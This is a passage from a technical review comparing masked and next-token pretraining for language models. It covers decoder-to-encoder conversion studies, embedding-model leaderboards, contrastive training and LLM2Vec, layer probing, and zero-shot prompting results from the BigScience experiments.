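Most people who want an encoder won't train a decoder first, but they can download a pretrained one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues therefore took two finished 610-million-parameter models, one pretrained with masking and the other with next-token prediction, and trained both further with masking. Both had already processed 100 billion tokens and gone through learning-rate decay.

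| Extra masked steps | Starting model | MNLI | Entity tagging | SQuAD 2.0 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | masked | 82.6 | 92.2 | 70.6 | 79.6 |
| 0 | next-token | 75.5 | 92.7 | 56.4 | 76.2 |
| 2,000 | masked | 82.9 | 92.2 | 71.1 | 80.4 |
| 2,000 | next-token | 78.2 | 92.9 | 59.1 | 78.6 |
| 12,000 | masked | 83.2 | 92.3 | 72.4 | 79.9 |
| 12,000 | next-token | 83.1 | 92.8 | 65.6 | 80.3 |
| 22,000 | masked | 83.3 | 92.1 | 72.8 | 80.5 |
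| 22,000 | next-token | 84.0 | 92.7 | 69.7 | 80.7 |

After 22,000 extra steps, about 52 billion tokens, the former next-token model led the masked model by 0.7 points on MNLI and 0.6 on entity tagging, and matched it in search. It trailed by 3.1 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.9 on SQuAD. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues write that the gap at finding answers was "effectively closed", which is true of the average over three datasets but not of SQuAD 2.0. The former next-token model was still improving faster than the masked one, so more steps might have closed the SQuAD 2.0 gap.

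The practical case for this method depends on already having a decoder trained on the first 100 billion tokens. After 12,000 steps of masking, such a decoder had a higher average in all four types of task than the masked model trained from scratch for 42,000 steps, although it trailed by 2.1 points on MS MARCO and 5.0 on SQuAD 2.0. For anyone starting from scratch, two-stage pretraining is the better choice. It reached 83.8 on MNLI and 72.3 on SQuAD 2.0 in 42,000 steps, while the converted decoder needed 64,000 steps in total to reach 84.0 and 69.7.

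### Ettin's decoders after 50 billion tokens of masking

Weller and colleagues ran a similar conversion on their Ettin models, which had far more pretraining. They trained each finished decoder on 50 billion tokens of MNTP (a third of that for the 1-billion-parameter decoder) at 15% masking, using the same high-quality text as in the last phase of pretraining. They compared the results with the paired encoders, which received no extra training. The table shows how far the decoder trailed its encoder before and after conversion.

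| Parameters | Gap on MNLI, before | Gap on MNLI, after | Gap on MS MARCO, before | Gap on MS MARCO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.1 |
| 32 million | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 68 million | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 150 million | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 400 million | 3.1 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |

On MNLI, conversion barely changed the smaller decoders' scores and slightly lowered those of the two largest. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder scored 87.6 and the encoder 91.3. Conversion helped more on search, where it removed between about two thirds and all of the gap between decoders and encoders across the six sizes. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder scored 41.4 on search and the encoder 42.2. Weller and colleagues conclude that converting a decoder for search is still worse than using an encoder,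 but the difference is no more than 0.1 points at 17 million and 1 billion parameters.

They also converted the encoders into decoders with 50 billion tokens of next-token prediction. At 400 million parameters, the converted encoder scored 89.4 on MNLI, lower than the original encoder's 91.3 but higher than the 88.2 of the decoder trained only on next-token prediction. Much of the first objective's effect therefore remained after a relatively short second phase, whichever objective came first.

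### Why the two studies disagree

Weller and colleagues attribute the rival result to its small training set. They argue that next-token training still benefits from its early lead at 100 billion tokens, but that encoders clearly beat converted decoders at trillions of tokens. They cite mmBERT, a multilingual encoder, as further evidence.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues object that Ettin's evaluation was too narrow. For the converted models, Weller and colleagues reported results on MNLI, MS MARCO and the text-generation tests. They did not report entity tagging, where next-token training did best in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study, or question answering, where it did worst. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also point out that Ettin did not vary the masking ratio or the split between objectives.

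Each side has a point, but the studies also differ in ways that neither complaint covers:

| | Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, continued pretraining | Weller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training first | 100 billion tokens | up to 2 trillion tokens |
| Masked training afterwards | up to 52 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Masked share of all tokens | up to 34% | 2.4% |
| Masking ratio | 40% | 15% |
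| Objective after the switch | ordinary masking | MNTP |
| Hidden words predicted after the switch | up to 21 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Fine-tuning on MNLI | at most 1,000 steps | one to four full passes |

The converted models in the two studies received about the same amount of masked training, but the masked models they were compared with received very different amounts. Ettin's encoders had predicted roughly 590 billion hidden words by the end of pretraining, about 80 times as many as its converted decoders. In the other study, the masked model that received the extra steps had predicted only three times as many as the converted model.

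After only 2,000 steps of masking, or 4.5% of its total training, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' converted decoder trailed the masked model by 4.7 points on MNLI but by only 1.9 in search. Ettin also found that a brief masked phase leaves a gap of about 4 points on MNLI and helps more in search. But 2,000 steps is only about 5 billion tokens, and Ettin's decoders had 50 billion tokens of masked training. If the absolute amount of masking decided the result, they should have caught up on MNLI. They didn't, which suggests that the share of training spent on masking matters, or that a network becomes harder to change after trillions of tokens of one objective. Ettin's lower masking ratio may also have held its decoders back.

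The timing of the switch relative to learning-rate decay is probably not the main reason the two studies' MNLI results differ. Both studies converted decoders that had already been through decay, but only one study's decoders caught up.

Short fine-tuning probably inflated the gains in the smaller study. Its next-token models probably had too few steps on MNLI to adjust to bidirectional attention, whereas masked training lets them adjust in advance. The rise from 75.5 to 84.0 therefore reflects both better representations and an adjustment that longer fine-tuning might have produced anyway. Ettin's decoders started from much higher scores and needed less adjustment.

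Boizard and colleagues ran a partial test at larger scale by converting Google's Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (600 million), both pretrained with next-token prediction on trillions of tokens. When the models switched to bidirectional attention only at fine-tuning, they did better at entity tagging and search but worse on XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI. When they were first trained with MNTP on 10 billion tokens, their XNLI scores rose above those of the original causal models, by 0.8 points for Gemma and 2.7 for Qwen. On Seahorse, in which a model rates summaries, the gains were 9.0 and 8.4.

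A short masked phase can therefore help a decoder after very long pretraining, even on an MNLI-like task. But neither Gemma nor Qwen has a matching encoder trained on the same text, so we can't tell from these results whether the converted decoders perform as well as such an encoder would.

Boizard and colleagues also found that longer conversion made the models worse at some tasks. When they extended MNTP from 10 to 30 billion tokens of English text, Gemma lost 7.0 points in Arabic search, and Qwen lost 2.0 in code search and 1.5 on mathematics. Averaging the converted weights with the original decoder's weights recovered much of the loss. Replacing a fifth of the English text with other languages, mathematics and code also helped. Their final 600-million-parameter model, which used both remedies and further training for embeddings, beat EuroBERT, a public encoder of similar size, by more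 than a point on a set of fine-tuned tasks. This result is evidence that conversion can be competitive, but it doesn't show that next-token pretraining is better, because EuroBERT had different training data.

### A detour through next-token prediction

Touchent and de la Clergerie started with pretrained encoders, ModernBERT for English and its French counterpart ModernCamemBERT, and adapted them to medical text. Such adaptation usually continues with masking, but they switched the encoders to next-token prediction with causal attention, then returned to masking for a tenth as many tokens. The control model used masking throughout, on the same text and for the same number of tokens.

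| Language and size | Tokens before the return to masking | Masking only | Detour | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 150 million parameters | 10 billion | 58.9 | 61.6 | 2.8 |
| French, 350 million | 25 billion | 63.0 | 64.2 | 1.2 |
| English, 150 million | 10 billion | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| English, 150 million | 50 billion | 77.7 | 78.0 | 0.3 |
| English, 350 million | 50 billion | 77.9 | 78.7 | 0.8 |

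The scores are averages over 8 French and 11 English tasks. In French, the smaller detour model won on all eight tasks and the larger one on five. The gains were greatest in assigning medical codes to long documents. On one such task, the smaller model scored 71.0 against 64.9. On the two French entity-tagging tasks, it led by 0.1 and 0.5. In English, the detour models won on 7 of 11 tasks at each setting.

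Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that training with next-token prediction first helps most when the subject is new to the encoder. ModernCamemBERT had been trained on general French web text, while ModernBERT's training mixture probably included medical papers. The English gain was also smaller at 50 billion tokens than at 10 billion, which fits Weller and colleagues' view that next-token training helps less as data grows, though the difference of 0.2 points is too small to show much.

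Just 1 billion tokens of masking after the next-token phase were enough for the smaller French model. The detour through next-token prediction beat masking alone by 1.3 to 3.1 points at every length of return phase tested, from 2.5% to 50% of the length of the next-token phase. In Ettin, 50 billion tokens of masking were too few because its decoders were learning the task for the first time. The French encoders had spent their whole pretraining on masking, so the final phase only had to restore that skill.

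#### Freezing layers to find the cause

To see what the detour changed, Touchent and de la Clergerie compared each layer's vectors in the detour model and the masked model. They also compared two masked models that differed only in their random seeds, to measure how much difference to expect by chance. In the bottom eight layers (0 to 7, out of 22), the detour model differed from the masked model 5 to 44 times as much as the two masked models differed from each other. In the higher layers, the ratio was close to 1. The difference in the bottom layers persisted through billions of further tokens of masking.

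They then froze some of those layers, keeping their weights fixed during one phase of training, to test whether the layers were responsible for the better scores.

| French model, 150 million parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Detour, all layers trained | 61.6 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen in the next-token phase | 59.3 |
| Layers 8–14 frozen in the next-token phase | 61.2 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen in the return to masking | 61.2 |
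| Masking only | 58.9 |

Freezing the bottom layers during the next-token phase removed nearly all of the gain, and the remaining 0.4-point lead over masking was within chance variation. Freezing the middle layers, or freezing the bottom layers only later, made little difference. The next-token phase therefore seems to help by changing the bottom layers early, and switching to masking doesn't undo the change.

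However, Touchent and de la Clergerie did not run a control that froze the bottom layers during masked training. Those layers may need to change for any adaptation to medical text, in which case freezing them would lower the score under either objective. The experiment shows that updating the bottom layers is necessary for the gain, but not that next-token prediction improves them in a way that masked training doesn't.

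Copying some layers from the detour model (trained with next-token prediction first, then masking) into the masked model doesn't transfer the full gain. Copying the bottom layers lowered the masked model's score on a diagnosis task from 32.8 to 31.9, compared with 39.9 for the detour model. Copying the middle layers recovered about a third of the gap. The layers adapt to one another during training, so the bottom layers alone don't provide the benefit.

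Touchent and de la Clergerie suspect that the effect lasts because next-token prediction computes a loss on every token, while masking 15% of tokens gives the network a much weaker signal for undoing it. In an exploratory test of the reverse order, they trained a Gemma 3 decoder on 10 billion tokens with masking and then 1 billion with next-token prediction. The masked phase had a much smaller lasting effect, but the test used a different model family and a different language.

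AntLM, a 2024 experiment that Touchent and de la Clergerie summarize, trained on only 10 million words and switched objective and attention pattern every epoch. It gained 2.2 points as an encoder and 1.0 as a decoder. This is consistent with a benefit at small scale, but is weak evidence about models trained on billions of tokens.

### A Turkish encoder trained in two stages

In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) tried to reproduce the two-stage result in Turkish. They trained two encoders of 149 million parameters for 10,000 steps each, one with masking only and the other with next-token prediction for the first quarter of the steps and masking for the rest. With a simple classifier on frozen vectors, the two scored almost the same, averaging 78.6 and 79.2 respectively.

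The models differed much more on search without further training, where the two-stage model placed a relevant passage in its top ten for 26.3% of queries and the masked model for 9.9%. Yılmaz and colleagues attribute this gap to the shape of the vector space. A single direction accounted for 28.1% of the variation among the masked model's vectors, compared with 11.9% for the two-stage model. Search compares vectors by angle, so one dominant direction makes all texts look alike. A trained classifier can learn to ignore that direction, which would explain why the classification scores barely differed.

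Yılmaz and colleagues' full-size model shows little sign of that advantage. It processed 237 billion tokens and spent only 16.6% of its main phase on next-token prediction, a share they had not tested. Its vectors for random pairs of sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The three Turkish encoders trained without a next-token phase scored between 0.78 and 0.94, so their vectors were better spread out. On TabiBench, a set of 28 Turkish tasks, the model scored 77.7, while two ModernBERT-style encoders trained with masking alone scored 77.9 and 77.6.

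These encoders also differ in their data and tokenizers, so the comparison doesn't show that the next-token phase was useless. The short experiment had only one run per schedule, and practical search systems train their embeddings further, which largely fixes the shape of the vector space. It is therefore unclear from the full run whether an early gain survives longer training.

### An experiment that would settle it

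No one has yet reported a two-stage run with trillions of tokens in which masking gets a large share. The materials for one exist, because Weller and colleagues released their training text in order, along with a copy of each model saved every 8.5 billion tokens. Someone could take an Ettin decoder a quarter of the way through its main training phase, while the learning rate is still high, switch it to masking, continue on the same text to the end, and compare the result with the paired encoder. The smallest Ettin model took about six days to pretrain on one machine with four GPUs, so a first version would need little compute. Models of 150 million parameters or more would be a better test, because the gap on MNLI is wider at those sizes.

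If that two-stage model beat the encoder, the small training set would not explain Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' result. If it only matched the encoder, next-token training would speed up early learning but be unnecessary in a long run. Further runs could switch to masking from later checkpoints, to find how small the masked share of training can get before the model falls behind. They could also test both 15% and 40% masking. Each schedule would need several pretraining runs, since the disputed gains are about a point. The models would have to be fine-tuned on all of MNLI and on tests of finding answers, where the converted decoders are furthest behind.

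## Why do models pretrained on next-token prediction lead text-embedding rankings?

In matched experiments, masked pretraining gives better text embeddings. Okada and colleagues gave encoders and decoders of the same size the same embedding training, and the encoders scored 1.5 to 4.9 points higher. Yet most of the best-known embedding models of 2025 and 2026 began as decoders pretrained on next-token prediction. This is most likely because developers can start from decoders that are larger and have had far more pretraining than any available encoder, and then add a great deal of embedding training.

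### The leading embedding models

Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models, released in 2025, were then the highest-scoring open-weight models on MTEB, according to software developer Simon Willison's blog. They keep the causal attention of the Qwen3 decoders they are based on. NVIDIA's *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B Model Tops the Multilingual Text Retrieval Leaderboard* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama later ranked first among open models for multilingual search. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, describes NVIDIA's newest family, which has models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. On November 30, 2026, this family had the best results on RTEB, a separate search benchmark.

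Developers publish more about smaller models. The scores below are averages over all datasets in the English and multilingual versions of MTEB. *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (Jina AI, 2026) gives the scores for Jina's model, and *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) gives the others.

| Model | Parameters used for text | Starting decoder | English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
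| Jina v5 text small | 677 million | Qwen3 | 71.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 596 million | Qwen3 | 70.5 | 64.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 308 million | Gemma 3 | 69.7 | 61.2 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 271 million | Gemma 4 | 68.5 | 61.4 |

Small differences in such a table depend on how the benchmark combines its datasets, which *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) examines. On the multilingual test, EmbeddingGemma 2 beats its predecessor by 0.2 points if every dataset counts equally, but loses by 0.5 points if every type of task counts equally. The choice of tasks matters too. On multilingual search alone, *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) reports 65.2 for a 311-million-parameter Granite text model and 60.6 for EmbeddingGemma 2.

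Embedding models remain popular mainly because they are cheap. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, Lee (2026) compared 26 embedding models, with 118 million to 14 billion parameters, with ten large language models on 37 tasks. The best embedding model scored 77.2, and the best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.6. But a language model cost up to 1,431 times as much as an embedding model of comparable quality.

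### What contrastive training changes

Every model in the table went through contrastive training, which teaches a network to give matching texts similar vectors. A training example might pair a question with a passage that answers it. For a text x with a matching text x⁺ and a set N of texts that don't match, the usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{x^- \in N} e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,\,x^-)/\tau}}$$

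Here sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.05, the right passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, and two wrong passages have 0.6 and 0.2. The fraction is then about 0.98 and the loss 0.02. If the first wrong passage had a similarity of 0.78, the fraction would fall to 0.60 and the loss would rise to 0.51. Training would push that passage away from the question and pull the right one closer.

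The wrong passages usually come from the other examples in the same batch, so developers don't have to collect them separately. They also add hard negatives, passages that resemble an answer but aren't one. A program can search for these automatically.

Neither masking nor next-token prediction compares two whole texts, so pretraining doesn't make the angle between two embeddings reflect how similar the texts are. This is why BERT's raw vectors did worse than GloVe's in search. Decoders have the same problem, and contrastive training addresses it in both BERT and decoders.

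Small models are often also trained by distillation, in which they learn to reproduce the vectors of a larger embedding model, called the teacher. Jina's model learned from Qwen3-Embedding-4B in this way, and EmbeddingGemma 2 learned from Google's Gemini Embedding 2. Their scores therefore partly reflect the teacher, and an encoder pretrained with masking could in principle learn from the same teacher.

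### LLM2Vec, step by step

LLM2Vec, the 2024 method that introduced MNTP, is the standard way to turn a decoder into an embedding model. It first switches the decoder to bidirectional attention.

The second step is a short run of MNTP, which trains the network to use the later words it can now attend to. Weller and colleagues put the length of this run at around 10 billion tokens, a fifth of what they used for most of their own converted decoders.

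The third step is contrastive training without labelled pairs. The program runs each sentence through the network twice, switching off a different random set of connections each time, and averages the final token vectors from each run to get an embedding. The two slightly different embeddings form a matching pair, and the other sentences in the batch serve as negatives. Developers can then add ordinary contrastive training on real pairs, such as questions and answers.

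Boizard and colleagues criticize the original experiments for not showing how much each step contributed, since they tested the steps together. They also note that most later developers dropped the MNTP step and went straight to contrastive training, either with bidirectional attention, as in EmbeddingGemma, or with the original causal attention, as in Qwen3 Embedding.

### Which steps matter: the BidirLM experiments

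Boizard and colleagues built their BidirLM encoders from Gemma 3 and Qwen3 decoders. They compared five versions of each decoder: the original, one with bidirectional attention switched on, and three that also received masked next-token prediction (MNTP), contrastive training, or both in that order. Contrastive training used 3 million English examples with seven hard negatives each.

In fine-tuning, bidirectional attention helped consistently only after MNTP. For embeddings, though, contrastive training mattered far more than MNTP. The contrastive-only versions beat the MNTP-only versions by over 13 points on MTEB in both model families, several times the encoders' lead in the matched experiments by Okada and colleagues.

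Contrastive training alone did worse than MNTP when the researchers fine-tuned the models on tasks such as XNLI and rating summaries. One possible reason is that the contrastive loss depends only on a single vector for the whole text, so it does little to make the network keep details about individual words. MNTP followed by contrastive training matched or beat either one alone on every task.

Vera and colleagues at Google left MNTP out of EmbeddingGemma 2. They say that such a stage can be costly and that earlier work found it unnecessary. Their choice is compatible with the results of Boizard and colleagues, who found that skipping MNTP hurt most clearly in fine-tuning. EmbeddingGemma 2 was tested as an embedding model, and it had a substitute for MNTP. Its embedding training began with about 300 billion tokens of text pairs, which Vera and colleagues describe as an implicit warm-up for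 bidirectional attention.

Bidirectional attention can't be the main explanation for the rankings either, because Qwen3 Embedding doesn't use it. On MTEB's code-search tasks, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 75.4 and PPLX-Embed, which has the same number of parameters, scored 75.8. *NeoMME* (2026) describes PPLX-Embed as a causal model converted into a bidirectional encoder. The two models' training differs in other ways, so the attention pattern may still matter, but its effect can't be large unless something else cancels it.

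### More parameters and more training

Qwen3's decoders had processed 36 trillion tokens before being turned into embedding models. Ettin's encoders processed at most 2 trillion, and the largest only about 667 billion. Weller and colleagues, who built Ettin, note that decoders are generally larger and more heavily trained, and that this coincides with decoders topping leaderboards.

The embedding training can be larger still. EmbeddingGemma 2 processed about 2.9 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video after its conversion, over four times the number used to pretrain Ettin's largest encoder.

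Ettin shows how a good encoder scores without that extra training. Weller and colleagues used ModernBERT's evaluation setup, and their 1-billion-parameter encoder averaged 56.0 on English MTEB. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B averages 70.5, or 64.7 if every type of task counts equally. The smaller model leads by at least 8.7 points, so parameter count can't explain the gap. Qwen3's pretraining on 36 trillion tokens may contribute, but the experiments on contrastive training suggest that most of the gap comes from how developers trained the model to produce embeddings.

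Larger models do better when other things are equal. *Giga-Embeddings* (Minkin, 2026) compared three models from one family, and the largest, with 10 billion parameters, did best on all four test suites. Only about 1.8 billion of those parameters are active for any one token. But thorough training can make up for much of the disadvantage of a smaller size. On code search, EmbeddingGemma 2 scored within 2 points of a leading model 28 times larger.

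The decoders in these results also had other advantages, so the results don't show that next-token prediction caused the lead. Next-token prediction helps only indirectly, because companies build large decoders to generate text and embedding developers can reuse them.

### Diffusion models as embedders

A masked diffusion model is a useful test case because it is about as large as a modern decoder but learns by filling in hidden tokens. In *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built the embedding model DiffEmbed from Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model. They compared it with decoders of similar size, each with and without the LLM2Vec adaptation, and gave all of them the same contrastive training on 10,000 to 16,000 examples.

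| Model | Long documents | Reasoning-heavy search | Search with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with LLM2Vec | 42.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| Mistral with LLM2Vec | 58.6 | 23.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 52.8 | 30.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 with LLM2Vec | 55.9 | 27.7 | 16.0 |
| DiffEmbed | 62.2 | 33.2 | 20.9 |

The DiffEmbed paper's abstract reports gains of 20% on long documents, 8% on reasoning and 2% on instructions. These are point differences from Llama 3 with LLM2Vec, the weakest of the adapted decoders on long documents. DiffEmbed leads Mistral with LLM2Vec by 3.6 points on long documents. On search with instructions, plain Mistral scored 21.5, slightly better than DiffEmbed. The diffusion and next-token models scored about the same on 15 ordinary MTEB tasks.

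Qwen2.5 is the most informative comparison because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on another 580 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics with the diffusion objective. Dream is therefore a converted next-token model too, and the experiment mostly compares a long masked conversion with LLM2Vec's short one. The long conversion scored 6.3 points higher on long documents. It also beat plain Qwen2.5 by 2.6 points on the reasoning tasks, but those tasks cover mathematics and programming, so the extra training text on the same subjects may explain some of that gain.

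Zhang and colleagues also switched off attention to later words at test time. On one set of theorem questions, DiffEmbed's score fell from 48.3 to 0.7 and Mistral's from 33.7 to 9.6. Both models had used bidirectional attention during contrastive training, so large drops were likely regardless of pretraining. DiffEmbed's larger drop fits the idea that it relied more on later words. On a programming task, Mistral's score rose from 20.7 to 34.9 with the same change, though the researchers found noisy labels in that task.

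A further limit is the small contrastive training set. DiffEmbed's lead over Qwen2.5 stayed large on the theorem questions as the number of examples grew from 2,000 to 10,000, but commercial models train on millions. E5-Mistral, an older embedding model trained on 2 million examples, scored 59.4 on long documents, close to DiffEmbed's 62.2.

### Which layer to read

Embedding models normally take their vectors from the last layer. In a decoder, training shapes those vectors to predict the next word, so they may not describe the text so far well. In "The early bird catches the worm", the last-layer vector at "bird" has to favour words like "catches". An earlier layer may hold more general information about the sentence.

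In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine decoders with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They froze each model, averaged its token vectors and trained a simple classifier on 24 multilingual MTEB classification tasks. They did this at eight points in every layer. One point is the output of the second normalization step, which rescales the vectors just before the layer's feed-forward part. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

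| Model | End of last layer | End of layer at 60% depth | Second normalization at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

Moving to 60% depth helped a little in most models and hurt in one, the smallest Llama. Reading the normalized vectors at that depth helped in all nine models, by 2.4 points on average. With this change, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 matched EmbeddingGemma on these tasks without any training beyond its pretraining, though it has about 40 times as many parameters. Odonnat and colleagues chose the 60% rule after seeing the test results, so the gain on new tasks may be somewhat smaller.

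The last layer is a poor choice for many masked models as well. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 smaller models and found that masked encoders did best in their late-middle layers. Across 383 combinations of encoder, task and setup, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average. That average overstates what a user could gain, because the best layer was picked separately for each combination. The study tested its four decoders only on multiple-choice tests, so it gives little evidence about decoder embeddings. These two studies therefore don't show that next-token prediction harms the last layer more than masking does.

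Contrastive training appears to move useful information to the last layer, at least in some designs. In Batra and colleagues' sentence encoders, which had already been trained this way, the last layer worked best when the embedding was a single token's vector, but early layers worked best when it was an average over all tokens. Odonnat and colleagues saw a similar shift in image models, where the middle layers did best before fine-tuning on unfamiliar images and accuracy rose steadily up to the last layer afterwards. The choice of layer therefore matters most for people who use a decoder's vectors without further training.

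### Would a 3-billion-parameter encoder beat the leaders?

Weller and colleagues conjecture that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would beat the current leaders, which have 7 billion or more. Their results on MS MARCO make this plausible. The 400-million-parameter Ettin encoder slightly beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder, and the 150-million encoder matched the 400-million decoder. The encoders therefore performed as well as decoders about two and a half times their size. At that ratio, a 3-billion-parameter encoder would match a 7.5-billion-parameter decoder.

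The ratio assumes a decoder that has never trained with bidirectional attention, but some leading embedding models have trained that way. A short run of masked next-token prediction (MNTP) brought Ettin's decoders within 0.8 points of its encoders on MS MARCO. Encoders therefore lose most of their advantage in search against decoders converted this way, and a 7-billion-parameter decoder would still benefit from its size. The conjecture is more likely to hold for classification tasks like MNLI, where conversion did not close the gap.

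A larger encoder would also need more pretraining to benefit from its size. On English MTEB, Ettin's encoders gained 1.5 points between 150 and 400 million parameters but only 0.5 between 400 million and 1 billion, probably because the largest was trained on a third as many tokens. Training a 3-billion-parameter encoder on the same 2 trillion tokens as the smaller ones would take about nine times the computation of Ettin's largest run.

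Ettin's models and the encoders that Okada and colleagues pretrained have at most 1 billion parameters, so neither study tests the conjecture. A fair test would train the new encoder and a converted 7-billion-parameter decoder contrastively on the same data, with the same teacher if there is one. Even if the encoder did better, developers might prefer to start from a decoder because someone else has already paid for its pretraining.

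## Which objective works better when a model is prompted and not fine-tuned?

Next-token prediction works better when a model is prompted straight after pretraining, especially if it has to recall facts or write more than a few words. Masked models can match or beat next-token models of similar size at choosing among given answers, but generating longer answers with them takes more computation. The ranking can change if the models are first trained to follow prompts on a range of tasks.

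### Continuing a prompt or filling a gap

A next-token model answers a prompt by continuing it. To sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative, a user can add "It was" to each one and check whether the model gives "great" or "terrible" the higher probability. One run of the model can score an answer of any length, and the user can also let the model write its own answer.

With a masked model, the user adds "It was ___." and compares the probabilities of the two words at the gap. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, call the text with the gap a pattern, and the rule that links words to labels a verbalizer. One of their patterns has a yes/no question, then a gap for the answer, then the passage. A next-token model couldn't use this pattern, because it would have to answer before reading the passage.

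Answers longer than one token are harder for a masked model because it predicts the token in each gap independently. If the tokenizer splits "terrible" into "terri" and "ble", for example, the model predicts each piece without using the other. Schick and Schütze instead fill the gaps one at a time, starting with the most probable token, which takes one run per token. On three tasks with longer answers, this averaged 85.7, compared with 80.2 for filling all the gaps at once.

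### Six models, before and after practice

The largest controlled comparison came from BigScience, a research project that was choosing a design for a 176-billion-parameter model. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) combined three architectures (a causal decoder, a prefix model and an encoder-decoder) with two objectives, next-token prediction and T5's span corruption. They left out encoders like BERT, which can only output as many tokens as they receive.

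The causal and prefix models had 4.8 billion parameters. The encoder-decoders had 11 billion because they needed twice as many layers to use about the same computation. Each model processed 168 billion tokens of web text. In the causal next-token model, the loss covered every token. In the other two next-token models, which predict only the text after a random split, it covered about half. With span corruption, it covered 18%.

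Wang and colleagues tested the models on two sets of tasks, without examples in the prompt. The first had about 30 tasks, with prompts modelled on those for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 next-token model. The second had 11 tasks with several prompts each, written for a 2021 model called T0. The researchers then gave every model multitask fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens of exercises from many datasets, all phrased as prompts, and tested it again. Most of the test tasks were not among the exercises, but three in the first set were.

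| Architecture | Objective | 30 tasks, halfway through pretraining | 30 tasks, after multitask fine-tuning | T0 tasks, after multitask fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | next-token | 42.4 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix model | next-token | 42.2 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | next-token | 39.6 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Causal decoder | span corruption | 37.8 | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Prefix model | span corruption | 37.7 | 51.0 | 55.2 |
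| Encoder-decoder | span corruption | 34.6 | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| Guessing | | 33 | 33 | 42 |

Halfway through pretraining, the span-corruption models scored so close to guessing that Wang and colleagues no longer tested them without further training. At the end of pretraining, the causal next-token model scored highest on the 30 tasks with 44.2, followed by the prefix model with 43.5 and the encoder-decoder with 39.9. On the T0 tasks, all three scored within a point of guessing, so those results don't show which is better.

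After multitask fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder trained with span corruption scored highest on both sets, beating the causal next-token model by 9.2 points on the T0 tasks but only 0.9 on the 30 tasks. It had more than twice as many parameters as the causal model, so the prefix model trained with span corruption is a fairer comparison. The prefix model beat the causal model by 3.8 points on the T0 tasks and 0.6 on the 30 tasks.

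Span corruption helped only when the model had bidirectional attention over the prompt. In the causal decoder, next-token prediction still scored 3.3 points higher on the 30 tasks after multitask fine-tuning. Artetxe and colleagues likewise found that in ordinary fine-tuning, masking and bidirectional attention helped only when used together.

The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. Causal decoders did much better on the tasks that appear only in the larger set, and much of that advantage came from LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, a task that closely resembles next-token training.

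#### Converting one kind into the other

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a developer could get both kinds of model without pretraining each from scratch. They took the prefix model trained with span corruption, gave it causal attention and continued with next-token prediction. After another 105 billion tokens, it predicted text as well as a causal model trained from scratch on 168 billion, a saving of about a third. In the reverse direction, a causal next-token model that switched to span corruption with prefix attention needed only about 30% as many tokens as a model trained that way from scratch.

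They then checked whether the cheaper conversion improved answers to prompts. All three models below had processed 219 billion tokens before multitask fine-tuning.

| Pretraining | Attention in multitask fine-tuning | 30 tasks | T0 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token only | causal | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Next-token only | prefix | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Next-token, then 51 billion tokens of span corruption | prefix | 52.3 | 54.9 |

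The converted model gained about 3 points on the T0 tasks. Wang and colleagues write that it also beat every other model on the 30 tasks, but in their full results it tied with the model that changed only its attention pattern. On the T0 tasks, it roughly matched the prefix model trained with span corruption from the start (55.2) and scored well below the encoder-decoder (60.6).

### Small masked models with 32 examples

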